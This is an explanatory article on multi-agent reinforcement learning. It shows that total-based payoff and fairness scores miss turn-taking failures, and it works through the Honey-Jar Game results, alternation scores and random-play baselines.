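# Coordination Failures That Payoff and Fairness Scores Miss in Multi-Agent Learning

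## What coordination means and what payoff and fairness scores measure

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to traffic lights at neighbouring junctions, robots in warehouse aisles and power producers bidding in an electricity market. Each agent acts, receives a reward (a number that expresses how good the outcome was for it) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers usually judge the group by adding up the rewards and, where the agents have separate interests, checking how evenly the rewards are spread. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) cites a review of studies of cooperative agents in which return (the sum of rewards), reward and win rate dominated the published metrics. Groups can do well on such scores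 and still coordinate badly, partly because of how the agents learn and partly because of how the scores are calculated.

### Agents that learn side by side

In a repeated game, the same agents play each other many times. In each episode, or complete play, the agents act and receive rewards, and then the game resets to its starting position. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or state.

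Q-learning is a simple and widely used way to learn a policy. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. That number estimates how much reward the agent will eventually collect if it takes the action there and chooses the best-looking actions afterwards. After every step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

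Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose an entry is 40, α is 0.3, and the action ends the episode with a reward of 100. No state follows, so there is no future reward to add, and the new entry is 40 + 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 58. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest entry but occasionally picks at random to keep trying alternatives. In large problems a neural network replaces the table.

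Treating a whole group as a single learner requires a table covering every joint action, which soon becomes unmanageable. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Independent learning avoids this by having each agent run its own learning algorithm on its own rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment. This takes little compute and reuses code written for single agents.

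It also rests on a false assumption. Q-learning assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but the other agents keep changing. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should always play paper. Once A learns to stop playing rock, paper is no longer B's best choice, although nothing B can observe about the game has changed. Researchers call this the moving target problem. An agent's expected reward can change even when its own policy doesn't, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that standard single-agent algorithms therefore lose their convergence guarantees.

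One partial remedy is the "win or learn fast" rule, under which an agent learns slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. This gives the other agents a steadier target. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments that Maisonhaute and colleagues review, learners settled at the equilibrium with this rule but not without it. But agents can settle without coordinating. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always betray each other are stable, even though both would earn more by cooperating.

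### Three meanings of coordination

A coordination failure occurs when agents do not reach a joint pattern of behaviour that is available to them and better for the group. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) adds that the failure must come from incompatible choices, not from one agent's inability to act well on its own. Neither definition helps much until someone names the pattern, and the literature uses "coordination" for at least three different patterns.

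The simplest form of coordination is avoiding collisions. Pedestrians crossing a busy market do this as they go, with no lasting agreement about who passes on which side. In the task-allocation testbed that Cardei and colleagues built, a collision happens when several agents pick the same task at once. The nearest agent keeps the task, and the others stand idle for that step.

Taking turns is more demanding because it depends on who gets the better outcome and when. Its strictest form is Perfect Alternation, in which each of n agents wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive episodes.

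A convention is one of several workable patterns of joint behavior, such as driving on the left or driving on the right, which are equally good as long as everyone follows the same one. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a regularity alone is not enough to make a convention, since everybody eats and sleeps and these are not conventions. Two groups of agents can each learn a sound convention in training and then fail when an agent from one group meets an agent from the other. Some researchers therefore run "cross-play" tests between separately trained partners.

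A single game can involve all three. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) studied one they named the Battle of the Exes in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*. Two former partners each want coffee, and the town has a better shop and a worse one. If they choose the same shop, neither gets anything. If they choose different shops, in one version of the experiment the better shop pays four cents and the worse shop pays one. Suppose one player takes the better shop every day and the other always gives way. They never collide, and together they earn all the money available, but one earns four times as much as the other, a gap they could close by taking turns.

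Players can also reach a fair outcome without alternating. In the experiment, chance decided each round which of two locations held the better payoff, so each player could keep to a different location and their payoffs would even out over time. But if one player alternates between the better and worse payoffs while the other always goes to the same location, they collide in half of all rounds on average. Each follows a sensible rule, but they collide because they don't share a convention.

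### How the scores work

Efficiency is the total reward the group collected divided by the most it could have collected. It equals 1 when nothing went to waste.

Reward Fairness is a ratio that is near 1 when the agents' total rewards are nearly equal. Two 2026 papers by Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues calculate it differently. *The Coordination Gap* divides the smallest total by the largest, while *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* divides the mean total by the largest.

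The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures income inequality. It is the sum of the absolute differences between agents' totals over every ordered pair of agents, divided by 2n times the sum of all totals, where n is the number of agents. It is 0 when all totals are equal. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used this equality score in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* to describe groups of agents harvesting a shared resource.

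Suppose two agents play eight episodes for a prize of 25. Agent A wins four times, agent B wins twice, and neither wins the other two. Their totals are 100 and 50, out of a possible combined 200. The Gini coefficient counts the difference of 50 once in each direction, which gives 100, and divides that by 2 × 2 × 150 = 600 to get one sixth. The last column of the table shows the same scores if B had won nothing.

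| Score | Calculation for 100 and 50 | Value | Value for 100 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 150 / 200 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Reward Fairness, smallest over largest | 50 / 100 | 0.50 | 0, or 1 if agents with nothing drop out |
| Reward Fairness, mean over largest | 75 / 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gini coefficient | 100 / 600 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Equality | 1 − 100 / 600 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

So the same play earns a fairness score of 0.50, 0.75 or 0.83, depending on the formula. The choice of formula matters more in larger groups. Suppose nine of ten agents share the reward equally and the tenth gets nothing. Mean over largest and Equality both give 0.9. Smallest over largest gives 0 if it covers all ten agents. In *The Coordination Gap*, however, Papadopoulos and colleagues compute it only over agents with a positive total, because otherwise a single excluded agent would make the ratio zero however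 evenly the rest shared. That rule leaves out the tenth agent, so the score is 1. Readers therefore need to know the formula and the number of agents to interpret a reported fairness of 0.9.

Perolat and colleagues use "efficiency" to mean the group's total reward per time step. They do not divide it by a maximum, so the figure cannot show how close a group came to the best possible result. Unequal totals are also not always a sign of bad behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence that prisoner can receive. Their outcomes differ even when both cooperate fully.

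### Why totals cannot reveal order

All these scores are computed only from the agents' total rewards, except that Efficiency also uses a fixed maximum. An agent's total is the sum of its rewards over the episodes, so reordering the episodes, while keeping each episode's rewards together, changes neither the totals nor the scores.

Write A for an episode that agent A wins alone and B for one that agent B wins alone, and compare two records:

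ABABABAB

AAAABBBB

With a prize of 25, each agent finishes with 100 in both records. Efficiency, Equality and Reward Fairness (on either formula) are all 1, and the Gini coefficient is 0. In the upper record neither agent waits longer than one episode, while in the lower one A wins four times in a row before B gets anything. All 70 ways to arrange four As and four Bs receive the same scores, though only two of them alternate perfectly.

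The argument applies to any formula that uses only the totals, including one that combines several scores, since the combination is still a function of the totals. It also applies to counting wins instead of rewards, because a count is a sum. The argument holds whenever both records are possible and the evaluator wants to tell them apart, even if the same agents could not have played the shuffled record.

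There is experimental evidence that the lost information matters. Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people to play the Battle of the Exes in pairs. Among pairs who could see each other move and change course, mean Efficiency was 0.84 and mean fairness (the ratio of how often each player got the better payoff) was 0.69, whether the gap between the two payoffs was large or small. But pairs playing for the larger gap settled into markedly more stable patterns from round to round, which the researchers found only by measuring how well earlier outcomes predicted each new one.

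Totals also don't show how rewards vary across episodes. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a miniature version of the card game Hanabi. A pair that earns 8 in every episode has the same average as a pair that earns 10 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the other 20%. The difference between these pairs matters a great deal if a failed episode is serious.

The reordering argument does not apply to scores that use the timing of rewards. For example, the Sustainability score of Perolat and colleagues is the average time at which agents collect rewards. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) takes the largest envy between agents after each round and adds up these values. If envy here means the number of wins by which one agent trails the other, the total is 4 for ABABABAB and 16 for AAAABBBB.

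A measure can be sensitive to order without measuring turn-taking. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Papadopoulos and colleagues use the sequence ABBAABBA as an example of clumped access. Its cumulative envy is 4, the same as for strict alternation, although each agent wins twice in a row at some point. Detecting that difference requires a measure designed to track turn-taking.

### Equal shares of very little

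A second limitation of the fairness scores is that they don't measure how large the agents' totals are. Multiplying every agent's total by the same positive number leaves Reward Fairness and the Gini coefficient unchanged, because the number appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Totals of 100 and 50 therefore score the same as totals of 10 and 5, and two agents with 1 each score as perfectly fair, just as two agents with 100 each do.

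The ratios break down when every agent's total is zero, because Reward Fairness becomes zero divided by zero. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *The Coordination Gap* that this happens when a group's members collide in every episode. If an evaluator counts equal totals of zero as fair, a group that fails completely gets the highest score.

Efficiency falls when everybody's total falls, so reporting it next to a fairness score repairs this fault. Some definitions of fairness also include the size of the rewards. Maisonhaute and colleagues present one that multiplies the agents' expected returns, so returns of 10 and 1 (product 10) oddly count as fairer than returns of 3 and 3 (product 9). Both repairs still use totals, or averages of totals, so they give ABABABAB and AAAABBBB the same score.

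### When a score masks a failure

The scores are still accurate, and an efficiency of 1 means that no reward was wasted. Masking occurs when a score looks successful but the coordination that people infer from it is absent. Masking therefore requires a score, someone who interprets it as evidence of coordination, and an independent standard by which the agents failed.

Cardei and colleagues found that trained policies with nearly identical return can differ substantially in how their agents coordinate. In one experiment, adding an explicit penalty for picking the same task changed how the agents coordinated but barely changed return. For someone who cares only about return, the policies were equally good. The similar returns are misleading only if they are taken to show that the agents divide the work equally well.

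The standard has to come from the task. Two families can reasonably share a holiday house over eight weeks in the pattern AAAABBBB, but the same pattern works badly on a single-lane bridge, an example from *Temporal Fair Division*, because one vehicle can hold up another for a long stretch even though their crossings balance out in the end. The standard must also be independent of the score being evaluated, which is difficult in practice. Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure by the agents' incompatible choices, but their experiments count a failure whenever reward falls below a threshold. They acknowledge that reward alone cannot show whether the agents' choices clashed or one agent played badly, so they limit their claims to low reward.

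## The Honey-Jar Game: equal rewards among agents that do not take turns

In the Battle of the Exes, both players want the better coffee, and both get nothing if they choose the same shop. Played once, the game has three Nash equilibria, or combinations of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one player takes the better shop and the other takes the worse one. In the third, both choose at random. When the shops pay four cents and one cent, each player goes to the better shop with probability 0.8, which gives the other player the same expected payoff at either shop. The players then choose different shops only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and about two-thirds of the money goes unclaimed. They can be both fair and efficient only in repeated play, by taking turns or by keeping to separate locations.

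People do much better than this random equilibrium. In half of Hawkins and Goldstone's conditions, players picked a shop before setting off and could not turn back. These pairs reached a mean Efficiency of about 0.70, compared with an expected 0.50 for two players tossing coins. Pairs who could see each other and change course reached 0.84. When both players headed for the better shop, one often turned aside, because the worse shop still paid more than a collision. With the larger payoff gap, players held out longer in the early rounds and gave way sooner in the later ones, as conventions formed.

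### One jar and many agents

Papadopoulos (2020) extended the game to larger groups in a master's thesis, *Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents*, and argued that an outcome can be fair and efficient without turn-taking. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos and colleagues call their version the Honey-Jar Game, after bear cubs with one jar of honey. A cub that dips in alone gets a full paw. If a few cubs dip in together, each gets a small share, and if all of them do, they jam the opening and get nothing.

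Each agent has its own track with three positions: a start, a middle and the jar. Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla (2021) had already used this layout in *Alternation Measures for the Evaluation of Selfish Agents' Turn-Taking*. In every round, all the agents simultaneously choose whether to move one step or stay. The episode ends when at least one agent reaches the jar, or after 100 rounds if none does. An agent that arrives alone has an exclusive win and receives 100. In a partial tie, where several agents but not all arrive together, each agent that arrives receives 100/n under the "linear" rule or 100/n² under the "quadratic" rule, where n is the size of the whole group. Agents that have not arrived get zero, and if all the agents arrive together, they all get zero.

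Under that last rule, an agent that gives way in the Honey-Jar Game gets nothing in that episode, whereas in the Battle of the Exes the player who gives way still gets the worse coffee. The agent can gain from giving way only if the others let it win later.

### The learners and what they could have learned

The researchers trained groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 agents. Each agent kept its own Q-table and could not send messages. Type-A agents observed everyone's position on the tracks, and Type-B agents also observed who had won the previous episode. The five group sizes, two agent types and two tie rules made 20 configurations. The learning rate was 0.3 and the discount factor 0.999. The probability of a random action fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.004 over the first 75% of the episodes and then stayed there. Training lasted from 1,000 episodes for two agents to 385,281 for ten. For comparison,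 random agents that chose "move" half the time played 10,000 episodes at each group size.

The simple learning method is probably not why the agents did badly. Three Type-A agents can be in only eight combinations of positions before someone reaches the jar, so each needs a table of 16 entries. The researchers also replaced the table with a neural network, a deep Q-network (DQN), for three Type-A agents under the linear rule. The DQN did about as badly on their measures of alternation, though they ran this check at only one group size.

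What the agents could observe matters more. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that both state types can represent a policy of taking turns in a fixed order. This cannot be right for Type-A agents with fixed, deterministic policies, because every episode starts from the same positions and the agents would replay the same episode each time. They could alternate only if further learning kept changing their choices between episodes.

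Only Type-B agents had the information to take turns with a fixed policy, but Type-A agents could still have avoided collisions. One could always go to the jar while the rest stayed put, which wastes nothing but gives that agent all the reward. They could also move rarely and at random. Two agents that ignore each other and move with probability 0.1 in each round arrive together in only 2.6% of episodes. Their Efficiency would be about 0.97, and their rewards would even out over time. Low Efficiency among Type-A agents is therefore a coordination failure, in which they fail to produce a run of exclusive wins.

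### What Efficiency and Reward Fairness recorded

In *Temporal Fair Division*, Papadopoulos and colleagues give both scores for Type-A agents under the linear tie rule:

| Agents | Efficiency, learned | Efficiency, random | Reward Fairness, learned | Reward Fairness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.818 | 0.490 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.866 | 0.921 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.457 | 0.727 | 0.963 | 0.954 |
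| 8 | 0.402 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.443 | 0.989 | 0.913 |

Three learners had an Efficiency of only 0.517, the share of the available reward they collected, while random agents reached 0.866. From the learners' Reward Fairness alone, 0.921, a reader would conclude that they shared the jar well, but random agents scored higher on that measure too, at 0.972.

The Efficiency of 0.517 also implies that the learners often got nothing. With three agents, the smallest payout is a two-way tie at 33 each, so any episode that pays anything pays at least two-thirds of the maximum. An average of 0.517 therefore requires that at least 22% of episodes paid nobody. For random agents, the formula for random arrival times in *The Coordination Gap* gives 4% of episodes paying nobody. Their coin tosses spread out their arrivals, so one of them gets to the jar alone in 68% of episodes.

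Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude in *The Coordination Gap* that traditional metrics do not detect coordination failure. Their results support a narrower claim, that the failure is hidden by the fairness ratios and by reading any of these scores without a baseline. Efficiency is below the random baseline at all five group sizes, so it does reveal a failure when compared with that baseline. Without the comparison, few readers could tell whether a score of 0.517 is good or bad in an unfamiliar game.

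The baseline depends on how the random agents behave. Random agents that moved half the time reached 0.818 in pairs, well below the 0.97 calculated above for agents that move one round in ten. A group can therefore beat the published baseline and still score lower than random agents that move less often.

Efficiency becomes less informative in larger groups, because two groups that get most of their reward from ties can have similar Efficiency even if they otherwise behave differently. At ten agents, the gap between learned and random play nearly closes, with Efficiency at 0.409 for learned play and 0.443 for random play. The random agents produce an exclusive win in only 19% of episodes, which accounts for 0.19 of their Efficiency, and ties supply the other 0.25. For the learners, one of the alternation scores explained in the next section implies that at most about 15% of episodes end in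 an exclusive win, so ties must supply at least 0.26 of their 0.409.

### Equal rewards without a single exclusive win

Ties can also make rewards equal. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play three episodes under the linear rule and arrive in these pairs:

{A,B}, {B,C}, {C,A}

No agent wins alone. Each takes part in two ties and earns 33.3 each time, for a total of 66.7, so Reward Fairness is 1. The group collects 200 out of a possible 300, so Efficiency is 0.667.

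Agents that keep tying can score even higher when there are more of them. If nine out of ten arrive together in every episode and the one left out changes each time, the total reward per episode is 9 × 10 = 90. Efficiency is then 0.9 and Reward Fairness is 1, even though no agent ever reaches the jar alone. Under the quadratic rule, the same ties would give a total reward of 9 × 1 = 9 and an Efficiency of 0.09. An evaluator who wants Efficiency to count exclusive wins needs a tie reward close to zero.

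Ties also affected the measured fairness. In *The Coordination Gap*, three Type-B agents under the linear rule had a Reward Fairness of only 0.640, against 0.921 for Type-A. One Type-B agent had joined far fewer ties than the others while winning exclusively about as often. Exclusive wins were more evenly split among the Type-B agents, with the smallest number of wins divided by the largest at 0.992, against 0.898 for Type-A. The Reward Fairness of 0.640 also shows that the companion paper's statement that this measure exceeds 0.92 for three or more learners does not hold for every configuration.

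*The Coordination Gap* leaves out agents that earned nothing when it computes the ratio of smallest to largest total. This creates a different problem, because the ratio can fall sharply when an excluded agent earns its first reward. Suppose A and B alternate perfectly for 1,000 episodes while C never reaches the jar. C is excluded, so the ratio is 1. If C instead shares one tie with A, C earns 33, A and B earn nearly 50,000 each, and the ratio falls below 0.001, even though C is slightly better off. Reporting the number of agents that earned nothing alongside the ratio would show how many were excluded.

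This rule probably did not raise the published figures. The agents explored so much that each almost certainly earned something in the long runs. Fairness was high because their totals really were similar, and agents can easily reach similar totals without coordinating when ties earn rewards and the runs are long.

### Why the learners fail

Papadopoulos and colleagues offer four explanations in *The Coordination Gap* but ran no experiments to distinguish them. The game's arithmetic and some related work provide some evidence for or against each one.

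They first argue that the reward for giving way comes too late for an agent to learn from it, even with a discount factor of 0.999, because an agent that lets another win is repaid only when its own turn comes, up to n episodes later. The discount cannot be the obstacle, since it would reduce the value of a win ten two-round episodes later by only about 2%. The reset between episodes is a more likely obstacle. In standard Q-learning, no state follows the end of an episode, so a win in a later episode never enters the estimate for a choice made in the current one. If the researchers' code follows this rule, even unlimited training would not teach an agent to give way in return for a later turn.

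The delay explains why agents don't take turns, but not why they earn less than random agents, which depends more on the rewards within an episode. An agent in the middle position never earns less in that episode by moving than by staying. If nobody else arrives, moving wins 100. If some of the others arrive, moving earns a share of a tie. If all of them arrive, both choices earn nothing, so an agent gains nothing by holding back alone. All agents rushing is therefore an equilibrium in which every agent earns zero.

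This is a more exact version of the explanation that the researchers call a "tragedy of the learning commons", in which each agent greedily pursues the large reward and the group suffers. Greed alone is too general a cause, since the people in the Battle of the Exes also played for their own money but had a reason to turn aside that the cubs lack. The researchers also tested a rule that divides 100 equally among all the agents that arrive, even if every agent does. With two agents, each then gets 50 from a collision instead of nothing, and the main alternation score fell by about a quarter. That fits the idea that the rewards cause the rushing. The score fell by about 10% with three agents and hardly changed with eight or ten. Under this rule, Efficiency would be 1 in every episode in which any agent reached the jar, even if all of them collided.

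Another explanation is the moving target problem. All the agents reduce their exploration on the same schedule, and the researchers suggest that they lock into a bad joint pattern when they stop exploring together. The training curves fit this explanation, since alternation improves early in training, declines as exploration fades, and falls below the random baseline well before the end. But the curves would look similar if the agents simply learned to rush. Giving the agents different exploration schedules or freezing all but one of them would help distinguish these explanations.

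The remaining explanation is that the agents cannot signal whose turn it is. The researchers add that a memory of one episode is too short when a full rotation takes more than three episodes, but one episode is enough to follow a fixed order. If the order is A, B, C, D, then B moves after A has won, C moves after B has won, and so on for any number of agents. The difficulty is agreeing on an order, because ten agents can rotate in 362,880 different orders. Memory did help in groups of eight and ten, where Type-B agents alternated better than Type-A agents, though still worse than chance. In groups of three or fewer, memory made almost no difference.

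Some evidence suggests that two agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) simulated robots playing the Battle of the Exes. Each robot remembered whether it had received the high reward, the low reward or nothing in the previous round, and had a built-in reflex to steer away from the other robot. With the larger payoff gap, pairs reached an Efficiency of 0.88 within 50 rounds, close to the human score of 0.84. Some pairs learned to take turns, and in others one robot dominated.

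Removing either part halved the Efficiency. Robots with only the learning component and robots with only the reflex both scored 0.46, slightly below the 0.50 expected from coin tosses. The reflex-only robots had a fairness of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the complete model. Ranking by fairness alone would therefore put them above the complete model, even though they collided in more than half of their rounds.

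This comparison shows that selfish agents without a communication channel can avoid most collisions when the game and the design of the agents help them. It doesn't show which feature the Honey-Jar learners lacked, because the two setups differ in several ways. The robots played in pairs, earned something for giving way, and used learning settings that the researchers had chosen to fit human data. Their learning rule also carried value from one round to the next, which standard Q-learning doesn't do across episodes.

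Being able to see a partner may not be decisive for people either. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, 10 of 20 pairs formed a convention in a first session without visual access, and 9 of 20 did so with it.

### How much weight the results can bear

The published scores appear to cover the whole training run. The formulas in *Temporal Fair Division* add up rewards over all episodes, and the tables list the full training budget as the number of episodes scored. The probability of a random action averages about 0.34 over a run. The Efficiency of 0.517 therefore describes three agents that were still learning and often acting at random. Their final policies could be better or worse, though the training curves suggest they were worse at alternating. It would be cleaner to score new episodes after stopping learning and exploration.

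Differences in run length also distort the fairness comparison. In the table, ten learners have a higher Reward Fairness than ten random agents (0.989 against 0.913), but the learners played 385,281 episodes and the random agents played 10,000. Random differences between agents' total rewards shrink relative to those totals, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. Over the longer run, the random agents' score would have risen to about 0.99, and Reward Fairness would hardly distinguish them from the learners.

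The formula behind the fairness column is uncertain too. For two agents, the mean-over-largest formula printed in *Temporal Fair Division* can never give less than 0.5, yet the table gives 0.490. Averaging over runs cannot explain the difference, because each run would score at least 0.5. The scores are probably the smallest total divided by the largest, as in *The Coordination Gap*, which reports the same 0.921 for three Type-A learners. The comparison between learned and random agents still stands if both columns use the same formula, but the printed definition is not a reliable guide to what the values mean.

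The figures in the table average only two runs with different random seeds, which is few for agents that may lock into very different patterns. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that two learners converge to a monopoly, but an average fairness of 0.490 could come from two moderately uneven runs or from one even run and one extreme one. Every run used the same learning rate, discount factor and exploration schedule, and all the results come from one family of games. They therefore present the learners as a documented failure case and make no claim about Q-learning in general. Within those limits, the shortfall in Efficiency is large for two to eight agents, but for ten it is too small for two seeds to establish.

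## Measuring who wins when: alternation scores and the chance baseline

The Honey-Jar learners collected less reward than random agents, but their totals cannot show whether they took turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore compared the record of winners with Perfect Alternation, in which each of n agents wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive episodes.

Under this rule, the first n winners determine the rest of the sequence. With three agents, episodes 1 to 3 need three different winners, and so do episodes 2 to 4. Both stretches contain episodes 2 and 3, so whoever won episode 1 must also win episode 4. The same order then repeats indefinitely, and every agent goes exactly n − 1 episodes without a win before winning again. The agents may settle on any order.

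### Round-robin and temporal fair division

A planner could produce the same pattern by round-robin, giving out turns in a fixed order and then repeating it. Economists and computer scientists study such planners in temporal fair division, the theory of sharing out goods that arrive over time. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) distinguish fairness on each day, over the whole period, and cumulatively up to each day. They point out that even if a planner knows the shares will even out eventually, this may not reassure the agents who are still waiting.

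An allocation is "envy-free up to one good" if no agent would prefer another agent's goods after one item is removed from them. The criterion allows a little envy because a single prize can't go to everyone. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2024) requires it to hold after every round. If exactly one agent wins each episode, no agent may ever be more than one win ahead of another. Each successive block of n episodes must then give each of the n agents one win, but the order can change from block to block.

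Perfect Alternation is stricter than the envy condition. Of the 70 ways to arrange four wins each for A and B, 16 meet the envy condition because neither agent is ever more than one win ahead, but only two alternate perfectly. The 16 include ABBAABBA but exclude AAAABBBB, where A is two wins ahead after the second episode. The difference between the two conditions grows with the number of agents. With ten agents, the envy condition lets an agent win first in one block and last in the next, with 18 episodes in between. Under Perfect Alternation, there are always nine episodes between an agent's wins.

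Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling*, prove that a central scheduler can keep envy within one good, and remove it completely every n rounds, if the same goods arrive each round and the scheduler can hold them back in a buffer of at least n/2 rounds. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite this theorem as a guarantee for Perfect Alternation, which involves no scheduler and no delays. They don't need it, because if each agent wins once in every n episodes, no agent has anything to envy at the end of a cycle. The theory also offers little help with learning agents, because it assumes a scheduler that can assign the turns.

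### Scoring a sliding window

Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla proposed six alternation scores, or ALT scores, in 2021. All six slide a window of n episodes along the record, one episode at a time, give each window a score between 0 and 1, and average the results. A record of ν episodes has ν − n + 1 windows. The three main scores use these counts from each window:

- f, the number of different agents that reached the jar at least once
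- τ, the total number of arrivals, counting every agent in a tie
- w, the number of episodes with an exclusive winner
- g, the number of agents with exactly one exclusive win
- Y, the number of agents that arrived in a given episode

The window scores are:

CALT ("complete") = (f / τ)² × [sum of (n − Y) over the window] / [n(n − 1)]

EALT ("exclusive") = w × f / n²

AALT ("absolute") = g / τ

The first factor of CALT falls when the same agents keep arriving. The second factor equals 1 when only one agent arrives in each episode, and 0 when all the agents always collide. EALT combines the number of exclusive wins with the variety of arrivals. AALT counts only agents that won alone exactly once.

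Consider three agents and six episodes: A, B, C, {A,B}, C, A, where {A,B} is a tie. There are four windows.

| Window | f | τ | w | g | CALT | EALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B, C, {A,B} | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.469 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| C, {A,B}, C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.667 | 0 |
| {A,B}, C, A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.469 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
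| Average | | | | | 0.602 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

In the second window, the values of n − Y are 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, so CALT is (3/4)² × 5/6 = 0.469. In the third window, C wins twice and neither A nor B wins alone, but CALT and EALT are the same as in the second window and only AALT differs.

The three-way rotation of ties from the previous section, {A,B}, {B,C}, {C,A}, had an Efficiency of 0.667 and a perfect Reward Fairness, but its CALT is only 0.125. The first factor is (3/6)² = 0.25 because the three agents make six arrivals, and the second is 3/6 = 0.5 because the three values of n − Y are all 1. EALT and AALT are both 0 because nobody wins alone. In the ten-agent version, where nine agents tie every time, Efficiency is 0.9 and CALT is about 0.001.

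ALT scores also depend on the order of wins when there are no ties. ABABABAB has a CALT of 1, ABBAABBA 0.68 and AAAABBBB 0.36, though every payoff score is the same for all three. If one of two agents wins every episode, AALT is 0, but CALT is 0.25 and EALT is 0.5. A CALT of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

### What random play scores

Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated random agents for this comparison and measured their scores. For CALT only, they also calculated the expected score analytically. A random agent moves with probability ½ in each round and needs two moves to reach the jar. It arrives in round t if it moves exactly once in the first t − 1 rounds and again in round t, which has probability (t − 1)/2ᵗ. It has not arrived by the end of round t if it has moved at most once, which has probability (t + 1)/2ᵗ.

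For k agents to arrive together at the end of an episode, those k must arrive in the same round while the other n − k are still on their way. Adding up over all possible rounds gives:

P(k arrive) = C(n, k) × Σ [(t − 1)/2ᵗ]ᵏ × [(t + 1)/2ᵗ]ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for t = 2, 3, 4, …

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of n. With three agents, one arrives alone in 68.1% of episodes, two tie in 27.9% and all three collide in 4.0%.

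Because the episodes are independent and every agent is equally likely to win, the expected CALT can be calculated by listing the possible windows. Three exclusive wins in a row have probability 0.681³, or about 32%. The three winners are all different in two-ninths of those cases, so random play produces a perfectly alternating window about 7% of the time. Other windows earn partial credit, and the average over all windows is 0.360. The researchers' simulation of 10,000 episodes gave 0.359.

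| Agents | Random episodes with an exclusive winner | CALT, predicted | CALT, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.5% | 0.481 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 68.1% | 0.360 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 48.3% | 0.244 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 28.3% | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 0.110 | 0.111 |

The close match is good evidence that the simulation and the scoring code work as described. As with Efficiency, though, the baseline would be higher for pairs that moved less often. For two random agents that each move in one round in ten, the same kind of calculation gives a CALT of about 0.60.

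### Two ways to be below chance

Papadopoulos and colleagues report the gap between learned and random play in two forms:

Relative change = (learned − random) / random

Coordination Score = (learned − random) / (1 − random)

Relative change divides the gap between the learners' score and the random score by the random score, while the Coordination Score divides it by the distance from the random score to Perfect Alternation. Five learners that could remember the previous winner had a CALT of 0.062, against 0.243 for random agents, a gap of about −0.18. Dividing by 0.243 gives a relative change of −74%, and dividing by 0.757 gives a Coordination Score of −24%. "74% below random" and "24% below" therefore describe the same result.

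The next table covers the learners with memory under the linear tie rule. Its last two columns give CALT as an equivalent number of alternating agents.

| Agents | CALT, learned | CALT, random | Relative change | Coordination Score | Equivalent agents, learned | Equivalent agents, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 | −33.7% | −31.8% | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 | −60.3% | −33.7% | 1.13 | 1.80 |
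| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 | −74.3% | −23.8% | 1.25 | 2.46 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 | −68.2% | −11.7% | 1.73 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 | −56.6% | −7.1% | 2.19 | 3.33 |

The five-agent group did worst by relative change, but the three-agent group did worst by Coordination Score. The Coordination Score is a poor measure for comparing these groups because its lowest possible value depends on the baseline. Ten agents with a CALT of 0 would have a Coordination Score of only −12.5%, so the ten-agent group's −7.1% is more than half of the lowest possible value. The Coordination Score suits groups that score above chance, for which it ranges from 0 to 100% at any group size. Below chance, relative change is easier to interpret because its minimum is always −100%.

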